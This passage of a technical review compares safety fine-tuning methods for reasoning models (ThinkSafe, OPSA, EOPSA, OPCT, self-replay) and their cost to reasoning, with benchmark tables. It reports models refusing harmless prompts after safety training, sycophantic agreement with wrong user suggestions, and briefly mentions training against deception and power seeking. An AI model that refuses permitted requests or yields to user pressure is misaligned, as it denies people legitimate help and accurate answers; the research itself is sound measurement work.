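Lee and colleagues used only the smallest Qwen model to compare ThinkSafe with on-policy training. The GRPO reward combined a check on the answer's format with Llama-Guard's estimate of whether the answer was safe. The safety column averages the three harm rates and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Method | Safety | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | |
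| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

GRPO scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning than ThinkSafe but improved safety much less, so the two are hard to rank. Self-distillation matched ThinkSafe on safety and also scored 1.7 points higher on reasoning, which suggests that fresh samples preserve reasoning better than fixed data.

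However, changing the loss on the same stored data closed nearly all of that gap. On harmless prompts, the KL version minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{start}} \parallel p_\theta)$ at each token of the stored answers. This trains the model to keep all of the starting model's next-token probabilities, not just to repeat the sampled token. The KL version was safer than self-distillation and took less than a tenth of the time, but scored 0.2 points lower on reasoning.

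### Rewriting outside safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, applied self-rewriting to safety examples. The target model restates an outside chain of thought in its own words, then does the same with the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or mentions the rewriting task, for instance with the word "rephrase", a filter replaces it with the original text.

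They trained all the parameters of s1.1-7B for five epochs, using the same settings for the original and rewritten data. R1-ACT contains 959 examples whose reasoning starts with an assessment of whether the request is harmful. Each cell shows average reasoning accuracy, followed by the percentage of safe answers to harmful prompts. The starting model had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

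| Dataset | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 |

Safety is nearly equal within each row, so this comparison is fairer than most. Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal, over half of the loss from R1-ACT and a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Reasoning still fell by 9 to 15 points with the rewritten data. On a 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered reasoning from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text, but the model trained on the rewritten text was about 3 points less safe.

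The learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, which also caused heavy forgetting with SFT in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Xie and colleagues also tried a gentler set-up, with a form of LoRA and a rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. In that set-up, training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data raised safety to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2. Training on the original data left the safety scores identical to the starting model's on all three tests, so the model seems to have learned nothing from that run. It is odd that rewriting a refusal would so strongly affect whether a model can learn it, and the result needs repeating.

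The reasoning tests also allowed only 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together. Training that changes how long a model thinks can therefore change its score without changing how well it reasons.

### What changes along with the author

A model's own refusals should contain fewer tokens to which it assigns low probability, so training on them should involve less imitation of unfamiliar style and reasoning. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average. For a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$, which equals 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. For Llama 3 8B, Wu and colleagues found an average perplexity of 4.83 on reference solutions to Python problems, 1.69 on rewritten solutions and 1.16 on the model's own correct solutions.

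They then tested whether it matters who wrote the training text, apart from how predictable it is to the model. They kept the reference solutions but left out of the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 40%), which was a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. Llama 3 8B improved by 3% to 6% on the target task, and its other scores stayed within 0.3% of where they started. Text from another source can evidently do as little damage as the model's own when the least predictable tokens are left out of the loss.

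The benefit of masking low-probability tokens may not carry over to safety training. A model that usually complies assigns low probability to the start of a refusal, so masking would remove the tokens that teach it to refuse.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of capability either. On Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35, yet the model reasoned slightly better after training on STAR-1 than on ThinkSafe's data. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, so the training may have been too short to harm the model's reasoning.

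Lee and colleagues' theory leaves the same room for doubt. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. Compared with training on a teacher's filtered answers, ThinkSafe's data are closer to the starting model by

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

nats on average. $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's extra distance on harmless and harmful prompts, measured from the starting model's own filtered answers, and $H$ is the distance that the refusal instruction adds. If the instruction distorts the model's style enough, the total can be negative.

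The best control for authorship in the ThinkSafe experiments swaps data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote a dataset with the same instruction, then trained on the other's. Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen lost 22.6 points and ended up well below R1-Distill, so copying a weaker reasoner can't fully explain the loss. But R1-Distill gained more safety from Qwen's data than from its own (14.3 points against 8.0), so part of its reasoning loss may be a result of learning more.

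Another control shows that training a model on its own words can still reduce its capability. When Lee and colleagues deleted the chains of thought from the refusals and changed nothing else, Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 57.8. The model had written all the remaining text, but that text taught it to answer some prompts without a chain of thought.

The source of the answers to harmless prompts also matters. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, with harmless SafeChain prompts mixed in. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when trained on SafeChain's answers to the harmless prompts. Training on its own answers instead lowered this to 5.2%, but the model gave slightly more harmful answers. A classifier checked the model's own answers but not SafeChain's, so the checking could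 explain some of the improvement.

A smaller worry is that Llama-Guard both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and scored the harm tests, which could inflate the safety gain. When Lee and colleagues filtered the data with a different classifier, WildGuard, the results hardly changed.

The datasets also differ in ways these experiments did not control for. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and rewriting varies its wording. That variety might protect reasoning ability whichever model wrote it. Xie and colleagues could have tested this by having another model do the rewriting, but they did not. ThinkSafe also uses roughly 40 times as many prompts as STAR-1 or DirectRefusal, and its instruction probably produces more outright refusals than SafeChain contains. No experiment matched the datasets on length, difficulty and number of refusals at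 once.

### Safety behaviour the model cannot yet show

A model can write its own safety examples only if a prompt can bring out the safe behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore expect ThinkSafe to fail on pretrained models that have had no safety training, since these may never refuse. They also tried sampling without the instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 30% of the time has only a $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$ chance of being kept, so the dataset consists mostly of prompts the model already handles well, and training on it did not make Qwen3-8B safer.

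Models that have had some safety training seem to need little further training to give safe answers. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten original examples, and safe answers rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful, so it must already have been able to refuse. But it also began refusing harmless prompts. It answered all of the harmless prompts in XSTest before training, and only 30% of them after training on ten STAR-1 examples.

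The wording of the added text also matters. Fu and colleagues tested three texts on three models. Depending on the text and model, the added text turned an unsafe answer into a safe one on 9% to 78% of harmful prompts.

López-Ávila and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B refuses manipulative political prompts with and without instructions to refuse. Without them, it refused 9.5% of the prompts. With them, it still failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts when given one attempt at each. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%, so the model was able to refuse almost every prompt. A developer who stops after one attempt will have no training examples for the prompts the model is most inclined to comply with, which may be the most useful ones to train on.

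Training on refusals alone made the model refuse too often. After training on the completed set, it refused 84.8% of the political prompts, but its refusals on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, rose from 2% to 74%. In another run, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Refusals of such prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

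In all of this work, the line between harmful and harmless came from outside the model. ThinkSafe uses dataset labels to choose which prompts get the refusal instruction and a classifier to judge which answers are safe. Llama-Guard's elections category covers false claims about how voting works but not political manipulation, so filtering with it could not have taught the model the boundary that López-Ávila and colleagues wanted.

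Training a model on many of its own safe answers doesn't ensure that it learns to answer safely. R1-Distill-1.5B wrote acceptable answers to 87% of ThinkSafe's harmful prompts. After training on those answers, it still gave harmful answers to 74% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the three harm tests, compared with 82% before. In Fu and colleagues' rerun, which trained all the parameters, it gave harmful answers to 58% after training.

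## Safety training on outputs sampled during training

Stored refusals go out of date as a model learns from them, so some researchers have the model write new answers throughout safety training. Their trials are more relevant to the alignment tax than experiments with chemistry or tool use, because the researchers train for safety or honesty and test reasoning before and after. But they usually made other changes when they switched from stored to fresh text, and these could explain some or all of the benefit.

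### OPSA and its two contexts

OPSA, from Fu and colleagues, uses the on-policy self-distillation described earlier, with a frozen teacher that sees one of two contexts. For harmful prompts, the teacher receives instructions that its "only allowed action is to refuse" and that it must not offer a safer version of the request, academic discussion or partial help. For harmless prompts, it receives instructions that describe the request as safe and forbid refusals and disclaimers. The loss at each token is the average of the two KL divergences between teacher and student, one in each direction.

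The method works only if the refusal context makes the teacher safer than the student. To find a good context, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 refusal instructions that varied in strength, length, framing, detail and the kind of refusal they asked for. They compared each instruction $c$ by its teacher flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}(c) = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with it}}{\text{all harmful prompts}}.$$

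For example, if a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and the instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. Measuring it requires no training, so a developer can try many instructions with little compute. The rate can't exceed the share of prompts that the model answers unsafely without the instruction, so it is better for comparing instructions on one model than for comparing models.

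Fu and colleagues checked the measure by training three models with three of the instructions. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. Their detailed results also show a rise in over-refusal, although they say there was none. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with instructions that had flip rates of 19%, 58% and 66% led the model to refuse 0%, 9% and 19% of the harmless requests in WildBenign. They give no reasoning scores for these runs, so a stronger instruction might also increase the capability loss.

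### Reasoning after three kinds of safety training

The main experiment used five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the same pool of SafeChain prompts for each method. In the table, "SafeChain" means SFT on that dataset's original answers, which a larger model wrote. ThinkSafe uses stored answers from the model being trained, and OPSA uses that model's current rollouts. All three methods trained every parameter at the same learning rate, so learning rate does not confound this comparison, unlike in many comparisons of SFT with RL.

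The figures are averages over the five models. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless prompts.

| Measure | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 87.5 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 87.6 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 40.3 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.1 | 66.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 |
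| MBPP (coding) | 58.9 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| Average of the five tests | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| Harmful answers | 54.1 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.7 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Safety score | 67.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |

The alignment tax is 4.5 points with the larger model's answers, 3.5 with the model's own stored answers and 0.4 with OPSA. Safety rises in the same order, so OPSA did not preserve reasoning merely by changing the model's safety behaviour less. The on-policy account predicts this pattern.

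The average makes the result look better than it is, because gains in coding offset most of OPSA's losses of 2.4 and 3.7 points in mathematics. Without coding, the average tax on the remaining three tests is 4.9 points with SafeChain, 4.4 with ThinkSafe and 2.1 with OPSA, so OPSA halves the tax of training on stored answers rather than nearly removing it. Results also varied by model, from a loss of 3.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B to a gain of 2.5 on Qwen3-8B.

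HumanEval and GPQA account for about 86% of OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe, and both tests produced some odd results. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each model tried each problem once. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 82.9 before training to 93.3 after OPSA, but it also rose to 92.7 after SafeChain, so fresh sampling can't be the only reason for the increase. One possible reason is that the tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which favors shorter reasoning. On GPQA, Qwen3-0.6B scored 19.7% after ThinkSafe, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It must sometimes have failed to give a usable answer, which doesn't mean it lost scientific knowledge.

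OPSA caused less over-refusal than ThinkSafe on average, but more in one model. Qwen3-1.7B refused 21% of WildBenign prompts after OPSA and 8% after ThinkSafe. Its rate of harmful answers also fell further with OPSA, from 14% to 4%, so it may simply have become more cautious overall.

### The missing control

OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in more than when the model writes its answers. ThinkSafe trains the model to reproduce the tokens in a stored answer, while OPSA trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. OPSA's teacher also receives an instruction to be helpful on harmless prompts, while ThinkSafe adds no instruction to them. The refusal instructions probably differ too, because Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's from their pool of 30 and call their version of ThinkSafe a faithful reproduction of the original.

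Fu and colleagues do not report a run needed for this comparison, in which the model matches the same teacher's probabilities, with the same contexts, on answers it wrote before training. If that run preserved reasoning as well as OPSA did, the benefit would come from the loss or the contexts, and developers could save most of the compute used for sampling throughout training.

There are some reasons to expect this control to do well. For a teacher $T$ with context $c$ and a student $p_\theta$, the average SFT loss over the teacher's own answers is

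$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

With unlimited samples from the teacher, training the model to copy them would be equivalent to training it to match the teacher's probabilities along the teacher's text. ThinkSafe stores only one answer per prompt and reuses it for three epochs, so the model also learns the random word choices in that answer. Matching the teacher's full probabilities at each position in the stored answer removes much of this noise without new sampling.

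The loss on harmless prompts could also protect reasoning. For these prompts, the teacher is the starting model with a reminder to be helpful, so matching it keeps the student close to its original behaviour, much like a penalty for drift. The version of ThinkSafe with a KL loss supports this explanation, since it also kept the student close to the starting model, but on stored answers, and preserved reasoning almost as well as on-policy self-distillation.

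Training on text the student has just sampled still has one clear advantage for safety. At the first token of an answer, the loss on full next-token probabilities is the same whether the text is sampled or stored, because nothing has been written yet. But once the student has written "Sure", OPSA can train it to switch to a refusal, and a stored refusal doesn't include that opening to learn from. This explains why sampling during training might produce a safer model, but it gives less reason to expect one that is better at algebra.

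Fu and colleagues support their account with a token-by-token analysis of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to 500 harmful prompts. The divergence between the safety-prompted teacher and the untrained model was greatest in the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Here" and "Sure", and faded after about the thirtieth. OPSA reduced this divergence more than ThinkSafe did, but OPSA training directly minimises it, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked. The analysis also covers only harmful prompts and can't show why mathematics scores fell less.

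Changing the loss alone can affect over-refusal. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on fresh rollouts with different orders of the KL divergence. The model refused 6.4% of harmless prompts with a mixture of both orders, 8.5% with the student first and 10.3% with the teacher first. The rate of harmful answers fell in the same order, from 15.4% to 13.6% and 11.8%. Fu and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for this test.

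The experiment has some smaller weaknesses. Fu and colleagues trained each model once with each method and chose the checkpoint with the best safety score, without regard to capability. On Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA reached that checkpoint after one of three epochs. A method that peaks early gets less training before the reasoning tests, which could be a real advantage of the method but makes it harder to attribute the reasoning results to the freshness of the data. When the researchers varied the amount of training data and the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, OPSA nearly always had the higher safety score, but they did not repeat the reasoning tests.

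### A re-run with different results

*EOPSA* compares several safety methods, including OPSA and ThinkSafe, both run from their official code. It covers Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion. The table shows averages over these models. Before safety training, 57.0% of answers to harmful prompts were safe, the models refused 0.9% of harmless prompts, and they averaged 68.0 on four tests of mathematics, science and coding.

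| Method | Text used for training | Safe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Larger model's, fixed | 91.0 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| ThinkSafe | Own, fixed | 81.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | Own, current | 88.1 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| OPSA | Own, current | 92.9 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | Own, current | 84.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| EOPSA | Own, current | 95.1 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

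OPSA no longer has a reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe here. They lost 1.6 and 1.7 points respectively, and scores on individual tests often varied by one to three points when the same model was tested again. OPSA's models were much safer than ThinkSafe's, but they refused harmless prompts about three times as often. ThinkSafe's official settings may also change the model less than those in Fu and colleagues' comparison, since Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

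The coding results help to explain the disagreement. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B solved 70.7% of HumanEval before training and 76.8% after OPSA. In *EOPSA*, it solved 86.4% before training and 83.5% after, so an apparent gain of 6 points became a loss of 3. The untrained model's much lower score in Fu and colleagues' tests was easier for a trained model to beat.

GRPO also samples from the current model, yet it reduced reasoning ability more than ThinkSafe did. This may be partly because GRPO made the models safer, but the result is further evidence that sampling from the current model does not by itself determine how much capability a model loses.

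EOPSA, the new method in that study, limits what the student learns from its rollouts, so that the teacher's poor guidance late in unsafe answers and its change of style do less harm. The method is as follows:

1. Take the first 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens of the student's answers to a set of harmful prompts, have the teacher finish them, and count how many of the completed answers are safe.
2. Limit training rollouts to the longest of these lengths at which the teacher produces a safe answer at least 75% of the time. Repeat the check every 50 steps.
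3. At each token of a rollout, compare the student's most likely next token with the teacher's.
4. Train only where the pair matches a list of safety-related changes, such as a teacher that prefers "But" where the student would write "First".

On Qwen3-1.7B, the token limit rose from 128 to 1,024 at step 50. The filter in the last step removed 98.5% of the tokens, leaving about seven per answer. These remaining tokens accounted for 7.3% of the total KL divergence between teacher and student. In this setting, ordinary self-distillation therefore mostly teaches style or unrelated word choices.

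Removing those lessons made the drop in reasoning smaller without changing the source of the text. Plain self-distillation and EOPSA both used current rollouts and the same loss, learning rate and number of steps. Plain self-distillation lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score by 2.3 points and EOPSA by 1.1, while safety rose from 83.5% to 91.2%. The length limit alone left the reasoning score unchanged, so most of the improvement came from the token filter.

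Training on one category of token at a time gave a similar result. Each of the three safety-related categories lowered scores on two reasoning tests by 0.1 to 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 points for the other three. One of the safety categories covers shifts from doing a task to judging it, such as "check" in place of "make". Training on that category alone raised the share of safe answers from 54% to 89%, using fewer than one token for every two answers. The differences in reasoning scores are close to the noise in the tests, but they are all in the same direction. If they hold up, much of the safety tax comes from updates that don't improve safety, and filtering tokens might also reduce the tax when training on stored answers.

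In another of the study's experiments, on-policy training greatly reduced reasoning scores. The researchers replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps and removed the filter and the length limit. Safe answers rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning loss grew to 7.4 points, compared with 2.3 for ThinkSafe on the same model. Reasoning scores also fell in Wang and colleagues' experiments with a teacher that changed during training, so developers may need to keep the teacher fixed to limit the loss.

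EOPSA also made larger models safer. Safe answers rose from 80% to 99% on Qwen3-14B and from 74% to nearly 100% on Qwen3-32B, while the average reasoning score fell by 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 5 to 6 points on both models. The study does not compare other methods at these sizes, so it doesn't show whether fresh sampling kept the reasoning losses small.

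### Training a model to ignore pressure

Alignment includes avoiding sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, as well as refusing harmful requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answer whether or not a user pressed them.

The method, OPCT, uses pairs of prompts. The student might see a multiple-choice question with the words "THE ANSWER IS C" added, where C is wrong. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, sees the question without those words. The student answers, and at each token $y_t$ the training reduces

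$$\ln p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \ln p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student, $p_0$ is the teacher, $\tilde{x}$ is the student's prompt and $x$ is the teacher's. Averaged over the student's own answers, this is the reverse KL divergence. Here the teacher does better because it sees less text than the student, so no safety instruction can affect its style.

SFT also used the model's own outputs. The starting model answered each clean question once, and SFT trained the student to give that stored answer to the version of the question with pressure. The comparison is therefore between newly sampled and stored text from the same model, which makes it more relevant than a comparison with a larger model's answers. However, the two methods use different training losses, as OPSA and ThinkSafe do.

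Across three models, the average rate of choosing a wrong answer suggested by the user fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and 8.1% with OPCT. These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway, so Han and colleagues also subtracted the rate at which each model chose the same wrong answer without the suggestion. The remaining effect was 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after SFT and 2.4 after OPCT. OPCT therefore removed about 75% of the effect, and SFT about 43%.

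Han and colleagues also tested safety awareness. The teacher received a relevant fact, such as that very young children should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the student had to learn to raise such dangers without being told. The training facts covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT did better than SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third. Some of the gain may come from caution rather than recalled knowledge, because the test also counts a refusal as a success. Llama 3.1 8B refused more harmless questions after training, but the other two models did not.

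Fu et al. and Han et al. both found that on-policy training made models harder to trick into harmful answers than SFT did in most tests.

The capability results for OPCT are much more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table gives scores after the models learned to refuse disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
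| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction following | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction following | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction following | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

The average loss across these nine results is 35.5 points with SFT and 9.1 with OPCT. But OPCT still caused large losses for Qwen3-8B, lowering its score by 21.6 points on MATH500 and 19.2 on GPQA. The MATH500 loss was only slightly smaller than with SFT.

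After SFT, gpt-oss-20b scored only 3.5% on a test with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model usually gave no valid answer. SFT probably changed how it responds rather than erasing its knowledge. Han and colleagues report that it refused far too often, and its training set consisted of 100 harmful requests with no harmless ones to balance them.

The amount of training also differed greatly. For gpt-oss-20b, SFT made about 110 updates at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and OPCT made about 16 at $5\times10^{-6}$. SFT used the higher rate on the Qwen models too. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that the tenfold difference in learning rate could alone explain much of the extra capability loss.

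In the safety-awareness training, by contrast, OPCT used a learning rate ten times higher than SFT on two of the models, and the capability results for the two methods did not clearly differ. OPCT therefore had a clear capability advantage only after the training in which SFT used a much higher rate than OPCT. But OPCT's high rate in the safety-awareness training also caused no obvious damage, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that on-policy self-distillation is less sensitive to the learning rate.

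Sycophancy training falls between these cases. SFT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points across the three capability tests, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the starting model's. The paper gives two learning rates for OPCT in this experiment, one below the SFT rate and one above, so it is unclear which method took larger steps. The abstract also reports a 28-point drop on MATH500 under SFT without naming the model. None of the drops in the table above is 28 points, so the figure may come from gpt-oss-20b after sycophancy training.

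Sampling outputs during training took much longer than training on stored answers. The three OPCT runs for sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, while six SFT runs took about 2.5 hours in total, including the time to generate the stored answers.

### Safety prompts, constitutions and other values

Developers often steer a model with a long system prompt, which comes before the user's message and describes how the model should behave. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) train the effect of such a prompt into the model's parameters. They use on-policy distillation with reverse KL from a teacher that sees the prompt, and compare it with off-policy distillation, which uses forward KL on text the teacher generates.

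One of their prompts concerned safety, but it asked the model to judge whether statements were hateful or otherwise unsafe, which is closer to a classification skill than to safe behaviour. Off-policy and on-policy training improved accuracy about equally. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 70.7% to 77.2% off-policy and 79.6% on-policy, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached about 83% with both.

To measure forgetting, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the safety prompt and tested it on medical questions. On-policy training kept medical accuracy near its starting level, about 4 points higher than off-policy training did. The teacher in this test was a 7-billion-parameter model, so the off-policy student was trained on another model's text, and the two methods also computed the KL divergence in opposite directions. In the mathematics and game experiments, where the teacher was the same model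 with extra text, on-policy training kept instruction-following scores at most 2 points higher than off-policy training did. The smaller gap may mean that which model wrote the text matters more than when it was written, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, power seeking and concealing uncertainty. The training data could not come from the agents or from any larger model. The best methods reduced all ten problems and passed a capability check, so alignment training without a stronger model's text need not cause an obvious capability loss. However, the check was lenient, rejecting a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test fell entirely below the starting model's.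 On a 500-question test with a starting score of 60%, a loss of 8 points could pass.

*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), a research note from the AI company Baseten, reports an experiment close to the control missing from the OPSA study. The teacher, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, was given a constitution that the student did not see. This document, adapted from Anthropic's constitution, contained principles about safety, helpfulness and honesty. The teacher then scored each token of the training text, which the student generated in one run and the teacher generated in another. Both runs used the same scoring formula.

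Baseten trained models on safety prompts, then tested whether they objected to 50 nonsensical questions. The model trained on its own rollouts objected more often than before, while the model trained on the teacher's text did not improve. Neither began refusing sensible questions. If this holds up, training on a model's own rollouts can help it apply principles in situations unlike those it trained on. But Baseten's note covers only one small model and a small test, and it doesn't measure mathematics, coding or any other capability that the training might have damaged. The two runs also differ in more than who wrote the text, because the scoring formula gives the reverse KL update only when the student writes the answers.

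## A model's own outputs as replay and as a repair step

In the experiments described so far, the model's own outputs contained the new behaviour, such as a refusal or a correct tool call. A developer can instead teach the new behaviour with text from any source and use the model's own outputs only to protect its existing abilities.

### Replay of the model's own text

OpenAI protected InstructGPT's abilities by mixing pretraining text into RLHF, but people who fine-tune a released model usually don't have that text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replace it with samples from the starting model:

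1. Freeze a copy of the model before training.
2. Give the copy only the marker that opens a text, and let it write whatever follows. Repeat this to build a collection of passages.
3. Train on the new task with the loss $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$, where $L_{\text{replay}}$ is computed on the passages and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The passages are a fixed set generated by the starting model, so they become off-policy as training changes the model. This does no harm here because the aim is to preserve the starting model, and its text remains the right target however far the trained model moves.

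The replay loss can be the ordinary SFT loss or the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model at each token. On the starting model's own samples, both losses push the model in the same direction on average, but the SFT loss is noisier, as in Thinking Machines' test of SFT on a model's own samples.

In a small test, a 2-million-parameter model learned four operations on three-digit numbers in turn. Its accuracy on earlier operations collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when its own samples were replayed during training. Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the opening marker, this model wrote text resembling pretraining data, including a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

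The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, and it worked equally well on the model's own passages and on pretraining text from OLMo 3, another developer's model. With the SFT loss, replaying the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. Matching the starting model's predictions therefore mattered more than the source of the text.

Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama with three multiple-choice tests, but Joshi and colleagues found most forgetting in tests that require written answers. Passages that resemble web pages may also protect refusals and instruction following less well than they protect general knowledge. Most of the other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

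Replay also has a limit, because a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. When researchers trained small English models on Spanish, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 had to give up some of one language to improve in the other. Developers pretrain some small released models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these may have little room left.

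Where there is room for it, replay is an alternative to a low learning rate. In these experiments, training took about ten times as many steps when the learning rate was ten times lower. With replay, the model could train at a high learning rate and still forget little.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, self-synthesised rehearsal, which creates whole training examples. Given two examples of an old task, the pretrained model writes a new one. The latest version of the model then rewrites the answer to reflect what the model has learned since. An algorithm groups the resulting examples by similarity and selects typical ones from each group to mix into the next task's data.

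The table gives the final score of Llama-2-7b across all the tasks it learned in sequence. The score measures overlap with reference answers. The two rehearsal methods replay equal amounts of data.

| Training | Five tasks | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Stored real examples, 10% of each task | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Self-synthesised examples | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| All tasks at once | 53.1 | 64.7 |

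Replaying the model's own examples worked slightly better than replaying real ones. Real prompts paired with the model's own answers also worked better than the real examples. This is some evidence that, when replay uses the SFT loss, it matters whether the model wrote the text.

Rehearsal protected general abilities less completely. Training Alpaca-7b on five new tasks lowered its MMLU score from 41.0 to 34.1 without rehearsal and to 37.1 with it. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a variant meant to protect general abilities. Developers use the model to reconstruct the instruction data used in its original alignment, then mix this with data for a new field.

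### Anchoring to a frozen copy

Anchoring also uses a frozen copy of the model, but only to compute predictions on the new training data, not to generate text. A penalty keeps the trained model's predictions close to the copy's. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) applied this to models that learn new facts and then give wrong answers to questions they used to get right.

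The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, such as which country a place is in. They measured forgetting on other known facts that they left out of training. For anchoring, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the question format, then froze that version.

| Training | New facts learned, % | Known facts retained, % |
|---|---|---|
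| SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| SFT with a penalty on parameter changes | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| SFT with LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
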